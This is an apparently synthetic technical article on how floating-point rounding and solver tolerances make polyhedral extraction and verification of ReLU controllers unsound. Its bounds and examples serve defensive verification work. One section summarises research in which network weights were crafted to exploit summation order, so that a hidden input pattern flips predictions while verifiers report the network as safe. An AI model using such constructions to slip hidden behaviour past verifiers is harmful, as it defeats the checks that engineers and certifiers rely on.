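# Floating-point and degeneracy issues in exact polyhedral extraction from ReLU networks

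## ReLU networks as polyhedral partitions, and where rounding enters

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers use such networks for many purposes, including as controllers that take the state of a pendulum, car or aircraft as input and return an action.

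Weighted sums are affine and the ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the network is a continuous piecewise-affine function. Its input space divides into polyhedra, and on each polyhedron the output is a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. Polyhedral extraction means writing out the polyhedra and their affine laws, either as a list or as an equivalent decision tree. Control engineers' existing methods for proving the stability and safety of piecewise-affine systems require this explicit form.

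The rewriting is exact in real arithmetic, but the programs that perform it use floating-point numbers, which round most results. Many also use linear-programming solvers, which accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. The extracted partition can therefore have a missing region, an extra region, or a slightly misplaced boundary. Running the network also introduces rounding errors.

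### Why the network is affine on each region

Take an input x with d coordinates. The first layer computes W₁x + b₁, a vector with one entry per neuron. Each entry is that neuron's pre-activation, the value it hands to the ReLU. A neuron is active where its pre-activation is positive and inactive elsewhere, and the activation pattern of an input lists which neurons are active. Once the pattern is fixed, the ReLU only keeps some entries and sets the others to zero. A diagonal matrix D₁, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, does the same job. The pre-activations of the second layer are then

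z₂ = W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂),

which is affine in x. The matrix and the vector in brackets on the right are the effective weights of the second layer for this pattern. Further layers repeat the step with their own diagonal matrices.

For a fixed activation pattern, each neuron's pre-activation is an affine function a·x + c of the input x. The pattern requires a·x + c ≥ 0 if the neuron is active and a·x + c ≤ 0 if it is inactive, and the inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a polyhedron. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, justify the closed inequalities by noting that a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero outputs zero whether it is labelled active or inactive. Neighbouring polyhedra therefore share their boundaries, and the network's affine functions on the two polyhedra agree there.

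A region is the polyhedron of an activation pattern, provided it has the full dimension of the input space. Some patterns yield a non-empty polyhedron with no interior. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) does not count these as regions, because they lie entirely on the boundaries of others. A facet is a face with one dimension less than the region, such as an edge of a polygon or a side of a three-dimensional solid. In input space, a deeper neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, because the effective weights change there.

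Not every pattern occurs. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes cut the space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a network with N hidden neurons, Vincent and Schwager report that N^d approximates the number of patterns in practice better than 2^N, the number of conceivable patterns. A few hundred neurons can still give 10⁵ to 10⁶ regions.

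### A network with three neurons

Suppose a network has inputs x and y, one hidden layer of three neurons with pre-activations x, y and x + y − 1, and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1). The three lines where the pre-activations are zero cut the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces, the maximum for three lines, so one of the eight sign patterns has no inputs.

| x | y | x + y − 1 | Inputs | Output |
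|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | first quadrant, beyond the line x + y = 1 | 1 |
| + | + | − | triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | x + y |
| + | − | + | fourth quadrant, beyond the line | 1 − y |
| + | − | − | fourth quadrant, on the origin's side of the line | x |
| − | + | + | second quadrant, beyond the line | 1 − x |
| − | + | − | second quadrant, on the origin's side of the line | y |
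| − | − | − | third quadrant | 0 |
| − | − | + | none | – |

The last pattern requires −x ≥ 0, −y ≥ 0 and x + y − 1 ≥ 0. Adding the three inequalities gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false.

### Three ways to extract the partition

The oldest approach is to subdivide the input space. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, start with the whole space as a single region and add the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. For each neuron and each existing region, a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) tests whether the neuron's hyperplane meets the region. If it does, the region splits in two, and each part is described by the old inequalities plus one new one. In the example, the neuron x halves the plane, the neuron y makes four quadrants, and the third neuron cuts three of the quadrants and misses the fourth. The method stores the regions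 in a binary tree, because a hyperplane that misses a parent region also misses everything inside it. It then takes an interior point of each piece and uses the signs there to identify the inactive neurons. In a very thin piece, any such point lies close to a boundary, so the method has to determine the sign of a small number.

Robinson and colleagues converted a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 5 neurons, which had learned the motion of a damped pendulum, and found 116 regions. Their largest conversion had 31,835 regions and took about a minute on a six-core desktop. Many of the pendulum network's regions were small, lay between closely packed boundaries, and added little to the shape of the output. Numerical tests for emptiness are least reliable on thin regions like these.

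Vincent and Schwager's marching algorithm avoids the layer-by-layer pass. It starts from one point, which must lie in the interior of a region, and builds that region's inequalities from its activation pattern. Many of these inequalities are redundant. To test a·x ≤ b, the algorithm maximises a·x subject to all the others and removes the inequality if the maximum is at most b. Each remaining inequality defines a facet with a neighbouring region on the other side. In the example's third quadrant, the maximum of x + y is 0, so the algorithm removes x + y ≤ 1. This leaves two facets, and the algorithm never tries the infeasible pattern.

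To cross a facet, the algorithm computes the neighbour's activation pattern. It recomputes the activation of any neuron whose hyperplane coincides with the facet, or whose effective weights are zero in the old region, so that the neuron's inequality reverses or vanishes. All other neurons keep their activations. This rule requires deciding whether two computed hyperplanes are the same. So does an earlier step, which deletes "numerically duplicate" inequalities before testing for redundancy. If two copies of an inequality remain and each is tested against all the others, each copy makes the other look redundant and the facet disappears. Vincent and Schwager used this method to enumerate about 100,000 regions for the closed loop of an aircraft that steers along a runway from camera images.

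A third family of methods tracks vertices instead of solving linear programs. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, starts with the vertices and edges of a bounded box. The method processes neurons one at a time, evaluating each neuron's pre-activation at every vertex. If the pre-activation has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, the neuron's boundary crosses that edge, and linear interpolation gives the new vertex. In the example, the third neuron is −1 at (0,0) and +1 at (2,0), so the new vertex is the midpoint (1,0). New edges then join the new vertices that lie on the same two-dimensional face. Working region by region would recompute each new vertex up to 2^(d−1) times. On two-dimensional inputs, the edge method ran on average 20 times faster than an existing region-subdivision program.

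The edge method assumes that hyperplanes are in general position, so that, for example, no more than d of them meet at one point. No existing vertex may lie on the next neuron's boundary, so that neuron is strictly positive or negative at every existing vertex. Berzins relies on a theorem that almost every ReLU network satisfies this condition. He also checked the computed vertices, and the neurons that should be zero at a vertex were zero to within an error about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the box, roughly the size of single-precision rounding. As he points out, this check is necessary but not sufficient, and it does not measure how far a vertex is from its true position.

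### Unfolding the network into a decision tree

A decision tree can represent the same partition. Each internal node tests the sign of one pre-activation, written as a function of the input using its effective weights, and each leaf holds an affine function. Such a tree is called "oblique" or "multivariate" because a test can combine several input variables. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a multivariate regression tree that agrees with it at every input, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds an equivalent oblique tree from the weights. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the transformation to convolutional and recurrent networks. Its derivation assumes that the activation functions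 are differentiable at the points of interest, so for ReLU it does not cover inputs with a pre-activation of exactly zero.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives the version closest to control practice. Its controllers choose the discrete action whose output neuron is largest. Starting at the root, the algorithm splits each node on a neuron that is active for some of the inputs reaching that node and inactive for the rest. When no such neuron is left, it splits on differences between output neurons until one action has the largest output throughout the node, which then becomes a leaf. The algorithm uses linear programs to check whether each prospective branch is empty, and creates only the non-empty ones. Unfolding the three-neuron example this way gives a tree with seven leaves, because after x ≤ 0 and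 y ≤ 0 the branch x + y − 1 > 0 has no inputs, so there is no third split.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network whose tree has three leaves: x₁ ≤ 0, 0 < x₁ ≤ 0.001 and x₁ > 0.001. The middle leaf is a strip 0.001 wide. A program might discard a much thinner strip, depending partly on the solver tolerance, which is the amount of constraint violation that the linear-programming solver accepts.

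### Floating-point numbers

A binary floating-point number has the form ±m × 2^e. The significand m holds the digits and has a fixed length, 24 bits in single precision and 53 in double, while the exponent e sets the scale. A number that needs more digits is rounded to a neighbour that fits. For one addition or multiplication, unless the result is too large or too small for the format, the computed value equals the exact value times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. This is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ (about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶) in double.

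The error is relative, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Near 10⁸, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. As a result, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Because floating-point addition is not associative, a result can change when a library splits a sum differently across processor cores.

A neuron is active or inactive depending on the sign of its pre-activation, which is a sum. The standard error bound for a sum of n products is about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values. This error is negligible far from the neuron's boundary, but close to the boundary the terms nearly cancel, and the error can exceed the result. For example, the third neuron of the example has an exact pre-activation of 2⁻²⁵ at x = 1, y = 2⁻²⁵, so it is active. In single precision, its computed state depends on the order of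 summation, because (x + y) − 1 gives 0 and an inactive neuron, while (x − 1) + y gives the right answer.

Rounding also enters when a program composes layers. Suppose three first-layer neurons all have pre-activation x, and a second-layer neuron weights them by 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ with bias −1. For positive x, its true pre-activation is x − 1, with a boundary at x = 1. Adding the effective weights from left to right in single precision gives 0·x − 1, which is never positive. The extraction therefore records the neuron as always off and loses a facet before running any linear program. Weights that differ this much in size are rare, but milder cancellation shifts boundaries in the same way.

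### Four objects that can disagree

With rounding in the picture, "the network" and "the partition" each stand for two things:

- the real-valued function, which the stored weights define when every operation is free of rounding;
- the running network, the same weights evaluated in floating point by particular software on particular hardware;
- the partition as computed, a list of inequalities and affine laws whose rounded coefficients one reads as exact numbers;
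- the extracted controller as it runs, which evaluates those inequalities and laws, or the splits of the tree, in floating point again.

The equivalence theorems apply to the real-valued function and the partition that an exact computation would produce. A conversion is sound if every property proved of the extracted controller also holds for the network it represents. Proving soundness requires showing separately that the computed partition matches the real-valued function and that the real-valued function matches the running network closely enough for the property in question.

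Someone verifying a closed loop has reason to want both, because the controller's action changes the state, which becomes its next input, so an error at one step feeds into all later ones. Chang and colleagues ask whether every starting state in a given set reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps. Vincent and Schwager compute invariant sets, which trajectories never leave once they enter. *Hyperlyve* (2026) concerns exact certificates of Lyapunov stability, which rely on a function of the state that decreases along trajectories.

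If the computed partition is missing a region of the real-valued function, such a proof skips every trajectory that passes through that region. If the extraction had lost the triangle in the example, the proof would not have covered the controller's behavior at (0.3, 0.3). A misplaced facet is less serious when the output is continuous, because the affine laws on its two sides agree at the true boundary and differ only slightly nearby.

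The real-valued function and the running network usually differ very little at any one input, though researchers have measured cases where a verifier's result and the running network disagree. The difference matters most where a proof has no margin for error. A slightly wrong action can move a state from the edge of an invariant set to just outside it, and the proof then no longer covers what follows. Controllers with discrete actions are more vulnerable to these errors, because near a tie between two outputs a tiny error can change which action is chosen.

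Finally, rounding can cause errors when the extracted controller is used. An input near a facet may fail the rounded tests of both neighbouring regions, so a lookup in the list of regions finds no match. A decision tree always returns an answer, but it may come from the wrong leaf. The trees of Chang and colleagues pass each pre-activation t through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and branch on whether the result exceeds 0.5. In real arithmetic, this is equivalent to testing whether t is positive. In double precision, however, t = 10⁻¹⁷ gives exactly 0.5, so the input takes the branch for inactive neurons.

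The gaps a proof must close depend on which controller runs in the loop. Chang and colleagues verify the tree but leave the network in control. With this approach, verification ran up to 21 times faster on one benchmark and twice as fast on another. Their guarantee applies to the physical system only if the computed tree agrees with the running network. An engineer who replaces the network with the tree must instead compare the tree with its own floating-point evaluation, and needs the original network only for claims about that network.

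## Choosing the network that the partition must match

Before extracting anything, an engineer has to decide which function the regions should describe. The stored weights define a single real-valued function but many running networks. There are three possible targets:

- the real-valued function alone, in which case a proof about the partition covers no physical controller until someone bounds the rounding error;
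- one fixed implementation, down to the order of its additions, in which case the proof covers that program on that hardware and nothing else;
- every implementation whose output stays within a stated bound E of the real-valued function, in which case the partition describes the real-valued function and the proof must tolerate an error of size E in the controller's output.

Most work on neural network verification analyses the real-valued function without discussing that choice. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, argue that verification should cover the network as computers execute it, with the additions in any order. A parallel program can group the terms of a sum in exponentially many ways, and a proof should hold for all of them. This suggests using the error bound E for polyhedral extraction, because a partition cannot reproduce a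 fixed implementation exactly and the tools that analyse such an implementation directly handle only very small networks.

### Why the partition cannot match the running network bit for bit

A neuron that adds 1 to a single input x between 0 and 1 computes one affine piece in real arithmetic. In single precision, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, so the computed sum is a staircase with about 8.4 million steps. A list of polyhedra that reproduced the staircase would need millions of entries for this one neuron.

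Evaluating the extracted law in floating point does not recover the steps, because it rounds at different places than the network does. Suppose two neurons in sequence have weights 0.1 and 10 and no bias, and the input is 3 in double precision. The network computes 0.1 × 3, rounds, multiplies by 10 and returns 3 + 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The extraction multiplies the two weights first, rounds the effective weight to exactly 1, and returns 3. The real-valued function equals 3 + 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, because the stored weight is slightly larger than 0.1. These values differ even though the input lies well inside a region. At inputs 1 and 2, the running network and the extracted law agree.

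Trained networks show the same irregularity. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of an image by at most 10⁻⁶ and plotted the change in a classifier's output. The output fluctuated irregularly even though every pre-activation kept its sign, so accumulated rounding caused the fluctuation rather than a crossing between regions.

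A bit-for-bit match would also apply to only one implementation. Jia and Rinard compared five ways of computing a convolution in the machine-learning library PyTorch and found different rounding errors in the output of the first layer. An engineer may not be able to tell from the network file which implementation to match. ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, does not fix the order of arithmetic operations, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

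### Wrong verdicts on ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard tested whether these small differences can overturn a verifier's result for a network that nobody has tampered with. They trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), using a standard method for making classifiers resistant to small input changes. They used the verifier MIPVerify, which encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers). MIPVerify is complete, meaning that in exact arithmetic it would either prove that no permitted change to an image alters the predicted class or return a change that does.

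They took 32 images that the verifier had certified from each dataset and adjusted the brightness until certification only just succeeded. They then searched for a permitted change to the image that altered the class the network output when run, and found one in 82 of 320 cases.

| Convolution method | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch default, CPU | 3 | 12 |
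| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, GPU | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method transforms the data first to save multiplications, but this makes rounding errors larger, and the method accounts for 32 of the 82 failures. The experiment used ordinary weights but unusual inputs, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often a verdict fails on a typical image. The result still matters for a controller because its proof must also cover the states with no margin.

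The experiment does not separate the two questions that matter for a conversion. MIPVerify passes its constraints to a commercial solver that works in double precision with tolerances, so some of the 82 verdicts may have been wrong about the real-valued function as well. CROWN, a verifier that over-approximates the network and sometimes reaches no verdict, gave no false certificates on the same images because its approximation left enough slack to absorb the rounding. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the brightness-adjusted versions.

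Manino and colleagues checked reported violations on networks and properties that nobody had chosen for their lack of margin. They translated six networks from a verification competition into C programs with 32-bit arithmetic. Three of the six were controllers trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart, join an aircraft formation and dock a spacecraft. For 208 properties, the competition's verifiers had returned inputs that violated the property in the real-valued model. The C programs also violated 206 of these properties; for the other two, none of the eleven inputs reproduced the violation. Manino and colleagues had no comparable way to test the verdicts of "safe", where an error would be dangerous.

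Zombori and colleagues instead measured sensitivity by randomly changing every weight of an ordinary MNIST classifier. With changes of up to one part in a million, MIPVerify returned the same verdict for every test image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, the share of images it judged vulnerable fell from 4.38% to 4.37%. Verdicts on typical inputs have enough margin that changes this small rarely affect them, which fits with Jia and Rinard's failures occurring where they had removed that margin.

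### Networks built to produce wrong verdicts

Rounding error can be large when someone designs the weights to exploit it. Zombori and colleagues extended the MNIST classifier with a few neurons whose combined output depends on the order of addition. As executed, the extended network changes its prediction whenever a faint pattern appears in the image. The pattern can be added to any test image without exceeding the permitted distance, so 100% of the images are vulnerable. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, as if the extra neurons were absent. All three solvers that the researchers tried also gave wrong verdicts on a small stand-alone version of the construction, at every parameter setting.

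In preliminary tests, three of four other verifiers also returned wrong answers. One of the three, RefinePoly, declared 33 of 980 images safe when none were, although it builds on a method whose designers claim soundness for floating-point operations. The fourth verifier, ReluVal, gave the right answer on the stand-alone network but could not process the larger one. When they could choose the weights, Jia and Rinard also got CROWN to issue false certificates. Their construction relies on the verifier merging always-active layers into a single set of weights, as extraction does to obtain effective weights.

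These results don't give a failure rate for normally trained networks, but they matter to anyone who certifies weights from a third party. Zombori and colleagues found that a random relative change of 10⁻⁹ to every weight breaks the construction. About half of the perturbed stand-alone networks lost the hidden behaviour, and MIPVerify with the Gurobi solver detected it in all the others. Raising the verifier's precision is less reliable, because a designer can exploit the new mismatch between the verifier's precision and the network's. Even a verifier that computes without rounding would miss a network that departs from its real-valued function on only one machine.

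### Verifying one fixed implementation

The alternative is to analyse the network's floating-point code directly with a software verifier, which models each operation with its rounding. Manino and colleagues evaluated eight such verifiers on 912 C programs known to be safe or unsafe, in roughly equal numbers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

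On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the programs correctly and gave a wrong answer on 3%; the rest ended without a verdict. The average share solved correctly was 42% for single layers with two to ten entries, below 10% for whole networks, and 3% for the reinforcement-learning controllers, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC was the only tool that solved any of the controller problems, with 80 of 296. It also gave 121 wrong verdicts across the benchmark, all reporting violations that do not exist. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, made no errors but solved only 162 of the 912 programs. It solved the six simplest of the 96 problems on one-input networks that approximate a polynomial.

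The tools have not improved steadily since then. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs with ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none. Other researchers avoid program analysis by building rounding into a mathematical certificate. For example, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) starts from limits on how fast the output can change with the input. For a controller with a few hundred neurons, analysing the code is still a research problem, but bounding the controller's rounding error takes a few matrix products.

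### Bounding the error of one neuron

Take a neuron that computes w·x + b, where w and x have n entries. A direct evaluation performs n multiplications and n additions, each with its own rounding factor 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. Every product w_i x_i passes through its own multiplication and at most n additions, so it picks up at most n + 1 such factors. The computed value ŝ is therefore

ŝ = w₁x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + w_n x_n(1 + θ_n) + b(1 + θ₀),

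where every |θ| is at most g = (n + 1)u / (1 − (n + 1)u). Subtracting the exact value gives

|ŝ − (w·x + b)| ≤ g(|w|·|x| + |b|),

with absolute values taken entry by entry. Since (n + 1)u is tiny, g is close to (n + 1)u. For n = 50 it is about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double.

*TAO* (2025) applies this standard model to each operation of large networks, including the language model Qwen3-8B, to decide whether results from different devices agree. It also considers probabilistic bounds, which grow roughly with the square root of n. These bounds are much tighter, but they hold only with high probability and under assumptions about rounding errors, so they cannot prove a claim about every input.

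The bound is a useful warning because it stays large when large terms cancel. The neuron in the previous section with incoming weights 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ has a true pre-activation of 1 when x = 2. Its bound in single precision is about 95, so a single-precision calculation cannot safely establish its sign. A deliberate cancellation like the one Zombori and colleagues used produces a bound that is just as easy to notice.

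### Carrying the bound to the output

Let h be the exact output of one layer and e a vector that bounds, entry by entry, how far the computed output can be from h. The next layer has weights W and biases b. Its pre-activations are wrong for two reasons: it receives an inexact input, which contributes at most |W|e, and it rounds its own sums. If H is an upper bound on |h| over all inputs of interest, the computed input is at most H + e in size, so

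e_next = |W|e + g(|W|(H + e) + |b|).

The ReLU does not increase this error bound. Its evaluation is exact, because it returns either its argument or zero, and |ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)| ≤ |p − q| for any two numbers p and q. This inequality holds even if p is positive and q negative, so a neuron that is active in the running network and inactive in the real-valued function causes no larger error than the formula already allows.

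The recursion starts with e = 0 if the network and the partition receive the same floating-point input, and E is the value of e after the last layer. A simple way to choose each layer's H is to compute |W|H + |b| from the previous layer's H, starting with the largest inputs. The program that computes E must round up or use exact fractions, because otherwise E could be too small.

### Two worked examples

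In the three-neuron network from the previous section, evaluated in single precision with x and y between −2 and 2, the hidden neurons have n = 2, so g is about 3u. The sum of absolute terms is at most 2 for the neurons x and y and at most 5 for x + y − 1, which gives error bounds of 6u, 6u and 15u. The output neuron has weights 1, 1 and −1, so these errors contribute up to 27u to its error. For its own sum, g is about 4u and the hidden outputs are at most 2, 2 and 3, which adds 4u × 7 = 28u. The total, E, is 55u, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

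For the input x = −2⁻²⁴, y = 2, the exact output is 1 + 2⁻²⁴ and the running network returns 1, so the actual error is u. The bound is 55 times larger, partly because it allows for rounding in operations that are exact here, such as multiplying by 1 or adding 0.

A more typical controller might have four inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of 50 neurons and one output. Suppose the absolute weights of each hidden neuron add up to at most 3 and its bias is at most 0.5. With n = 4, each hidden neuron has an error of at most 3.5 × 5u ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ and an output of at most 3.5. Suppose the absolute weights of the output neuron add up to 10 and its bias is 0.1. The hidden neurons' errors contribute 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to E, and rounding in the output neuron adds 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 35.1 ≈ 1.07 × 10⁻⁴, so E is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. In double precision, E is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³.

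The bound grows quickly with depth. If this controller had a second hidden layer of 50 neurons, with weights and biases of the same size as the output neuron's, E would rise to about 2.2 × 10⁻³ in single precision. Much of that growth comes from H, because worst cases are multiplied layer by layer as if every neuron reached its maximum at the same input.

Once the extraction has produced a region, linear programs over it give the true range of each pre-activation, and these ranges can replace H. A neuron whose pre-activation stays below −e throughout the region outputs zero in both the real-valued function and the running network, so it passes on no error. Each region therefore gets its own E, which is usually much smaller. Using these ranges safely requires bounds on the solver's own errors. A closed-loop proof can then treat E as a disturbance added to the controller's action.

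### What the bound assumes

The value of u must match the precision of the hardware's arithmetic, which may differ from that of the stored weights. Recent NVIDIA graphics processors have a mode called TensorFloat-32 that shortens the inputs of a single-precision matrix product to 11 significant bits before multiplying. If that conversion rounds to nearest, each product has a relative error of about 2⁻¹⁰, and E for the controller with one hidden layer rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 0.06. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine-learning hardware, keeps only 8 significant bits. Adding 50 products in bfloat16 gives g ≈ 0.25, which is too large for almost any proof.

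The order of the additions, by contrast, does not need to be known, because the derivation allows every term up to n additions and no way of grouping the sum requires more. Splitting the sum across processor cores or letting a compiler reorder it may change the output bits, but E remains valid. E also remains valid with fused multiply-add instructions, which round less often because they compute a product and a sum with a single rounding.

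The derivation covers only algorithms that add up the n products directly. Jia and Rinard write that optimisations using Winograd convolution or convolution by Fourier transform either invalidate such guarantees or require a new analysis. They recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Fully connected controllers normally use plain matrix products, so this mainly affects controllers that process camera images.

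The error model also fails outside the normal range of the format. An overflow produces an infinity and no bound applies, but checking that |W|(H + e) + |b| stays well below the largest representable number rules this out. Results very close to zero can lose their relative accuracy. In single precision, the resulting error is at most about 10⁻³⁸ per operation, even on hardware that replaces such results with zero, and adding a small constant to each neuron's bound accounts for it.

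A deployment tool may convert the trained weights to a shorter format or merge a normalisation step into the layer before it. The deployed weights then define a different real-valued function from the trained ones. This difference is not a rounding error in this sense, and E does not measure it. The extraction should start from the weights on the device, which are finite binary numbers and therefore exact fractions. Any scaling of sensor values before the network or of actions after it must be included as additional layers.

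### Networks whose arithmetic is exact

A network can sometimes be designed so that the real-valued function and the running network coincide. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of a step s₀ and weights to multiples of a step s₁, with s₀s₁ > 2E for some loose error bound E. With suitable biases, every exact sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁, and the computed sum lies within s₀s₁/2 of it, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. If the design also rounds activations back to multiples of s₀ after each layer, the network becomes a step function rather than the continuous piecewise affine function that extraction needs.

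A small controller can avoid the extra rounding if it uses integers small enough to keep every sum exact. Suppose four sensors deliver integers below 2¹² in magnitude, the weights are integers below 2⁸ in magnitude, and two hidden layers of 50 neurons precede the output. If each bias is an integer no larger in magnitude than the largest possible product in its layer, the sums stay below 2²³ in the first layer, 2³⁷ in the second and 2⁵¹ at the output. Double precision represents every integer up to 2⁵³ exactly, so no addition or multiplication rounds, regardless of the order of operations. The effective weights and biases are also integers within that range, so the extracted law reproduces the running network bit for bit at every sensor reading. However, rounding trained weights to so few bits changes the controller, so the engineer has to test its performance again before extracting the partition.

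## Testing with linear programs whether a region exists

Extraction methods based on linear programs must determine whether an activation pattern has a full-dimensional region or only a flat or empty set of inputs. A splitting method checks this for each part of a region it has just cut, and a facet march checks it, directly or indirectly, for the pattern on the far side of each facet. Three different linear programs can be used for this test. In exact arithmetic their results differ only for flat sets, but solvers use tolerances, so all three become unreliable close to zero.

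### Three linear programs

Let a_i·x ≤ b_i, for i = 1, …, m, be the inequalities of a pattern together with those of a box that bounds the inputs. A neuron whose effective weights are all zero contributes a row 0·x ≤ b_i, which holds for every x or for none, so a program should check such rows and remove them first.

The simplest test is to search for a point x that satisfies every inequality. This closed feasibility test separates empty sets from non-empty ones, but it accepts line segments and single points as well as full regions.

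To recognise flat sets, a program can look for a point with room to spare:

maximise t subject to a_i·x + t ≤ b_i for every i.

The optimal t is the largest margin by which a single point can satisfy all the inequalities. If t is positive, a small ball around that point also satisfies them, so the region exists. If t is zero, the set is non-empty but has no interior. If t is negative, the set is empty, and −t is the smallest amount by which loosening every inequality makes the set non-empty.

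The margin t is in the units of the pre-activations. The third program measures distance in the input space instead:

maximise r subject to a_i·x + r‖a_i‖ ≤ b_i for every i.

Within a ball of radius r around x, the value of a_i·x can grow by at most r‖a_i‖, so these constraints require the whole ball to satisfy the original inequalities. When the set is non-empty, the optimal r is its Chebyshev radius. This program is identical to the margin program when every row has length 1.

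| Set of inputs | Closed feasibility | Largest margin t | Radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-dimensional | feasible | positive | positive |
| Flat | feasible | zero | zero |
| Empty | infeasible | negative | negative |

In the three-neuron network with pre-activations x, y and x + y − 1, the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) has a largest margin of 1/3, at the point (1/3, 1/3), and a radius of 1/(2 + √2) ≈ 0.29. For the pattern with no inputs, the margin and radius programs return −1/3 and about −0.29. If the third neuron's bias is changed from −1 to 0, the closed set for that pattern contains only the point (0,0). The closed feasibility test then accepts the pattern, and both programs return zero.

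Many programs add the constraint r ≥ 0. An empty set then makes the linear program infeasible, so the engineer can't tell whether the inequalities were inconsistent by 0.3 or by 10⁻⁹.

### What the solver tolerance does to the answer

By default, the commercial solver Gurobi lets a solution violate each constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. The open-source solvers HiGHS and GLPK allow 10⁻⁷. Users can tighten Gurobi's tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and HiGHS's to 10⁻¹⁰, but both limits are still far larger than the unit roundoff of the double-precision arithmetic the solvers use.

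Suppose all rows have length 1 and the solver returns a point x and a radius r that violate each row by at most the tolerance τ. Then a_i·x + (r − τ) ≤ b_i holds for every i, so the true optimum is at least r − τ. A reported radius greater than τ therefore shows that the region exists, provided the solver met its tolerance. A smaller value could mean a thin region, a flat set, or a set that is empty by a narrow margin. A threshold slightly above τ is a good choice because it excludes regions that do not exist, although it also discards real regions thinner than the threshold.

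The tolerance τ applies to each row as written, so its effect in input space depends on the row's norm. Allowing a violation of τ in a_i·x ≤ b_i shifts the boundary by τ/‖a_i‖. With τ = 10⁻⁶, a neuron's boundary can move by 0.001 if its effective weights have norm 0.001, but by only 10⁻⁹ if they have norm 1,000.

This can hide a contradiction. The inequalities x ≤ 0 and 0.001x ≥ 10⁻⁷ have no common solution, because the second means x ≥ 10⁻⁴. Yet x = 5 × 10⁻⁸ violates the first by only 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the second by just under 10⁻⁷, both within the default tolerance of all three solvers. Once the second row is scaled to length 1, every x violates at least one row by 5 × 10⁻⁵ or more, so any of the solvers should detect the conflict.

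Vincent and Schwager divide every non-zero row by its length before they remove duplicate rows. With rows of length 1, the solver tolerance becomes a distance in the input space. However, the division amplifies rounding errors when near-cancellation leaves very small effective weights. If terms of size 1 cancel to leave a row of length 10⁻⁹, rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ in its entries grow to about 10⁻⁷, as large as the solver tolerance. Solvers also rescale rows and columns internally, so a solution may violate the original rows by more than the nominal tolerance.

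### A slab that an extraction can lose

Take the square [−1, 1]² as the input space and two neurons with pre-activations x₁ − 0.5 and x₁ − 0.5 − 2⁻²³. The output is 2²⁰ times the difference between the first ReLU and the second. There are three regions:

- for x₁ ≤ 0.5, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0;
- for x₁ between 0.5 and 0.5 + 2⁻²³, only the first is active and the output rises from 0 to 0.125;
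- for larger x₁, both are active and the output stays at 0.125.

The middle region is a vertical slab about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ wide, with a Chebyshev radius of 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. Its slope is 2²⁰, or about a million. Few trained controllers contain a weight that large, but five consecutive layers with a weight of 16 each produce the same slope.

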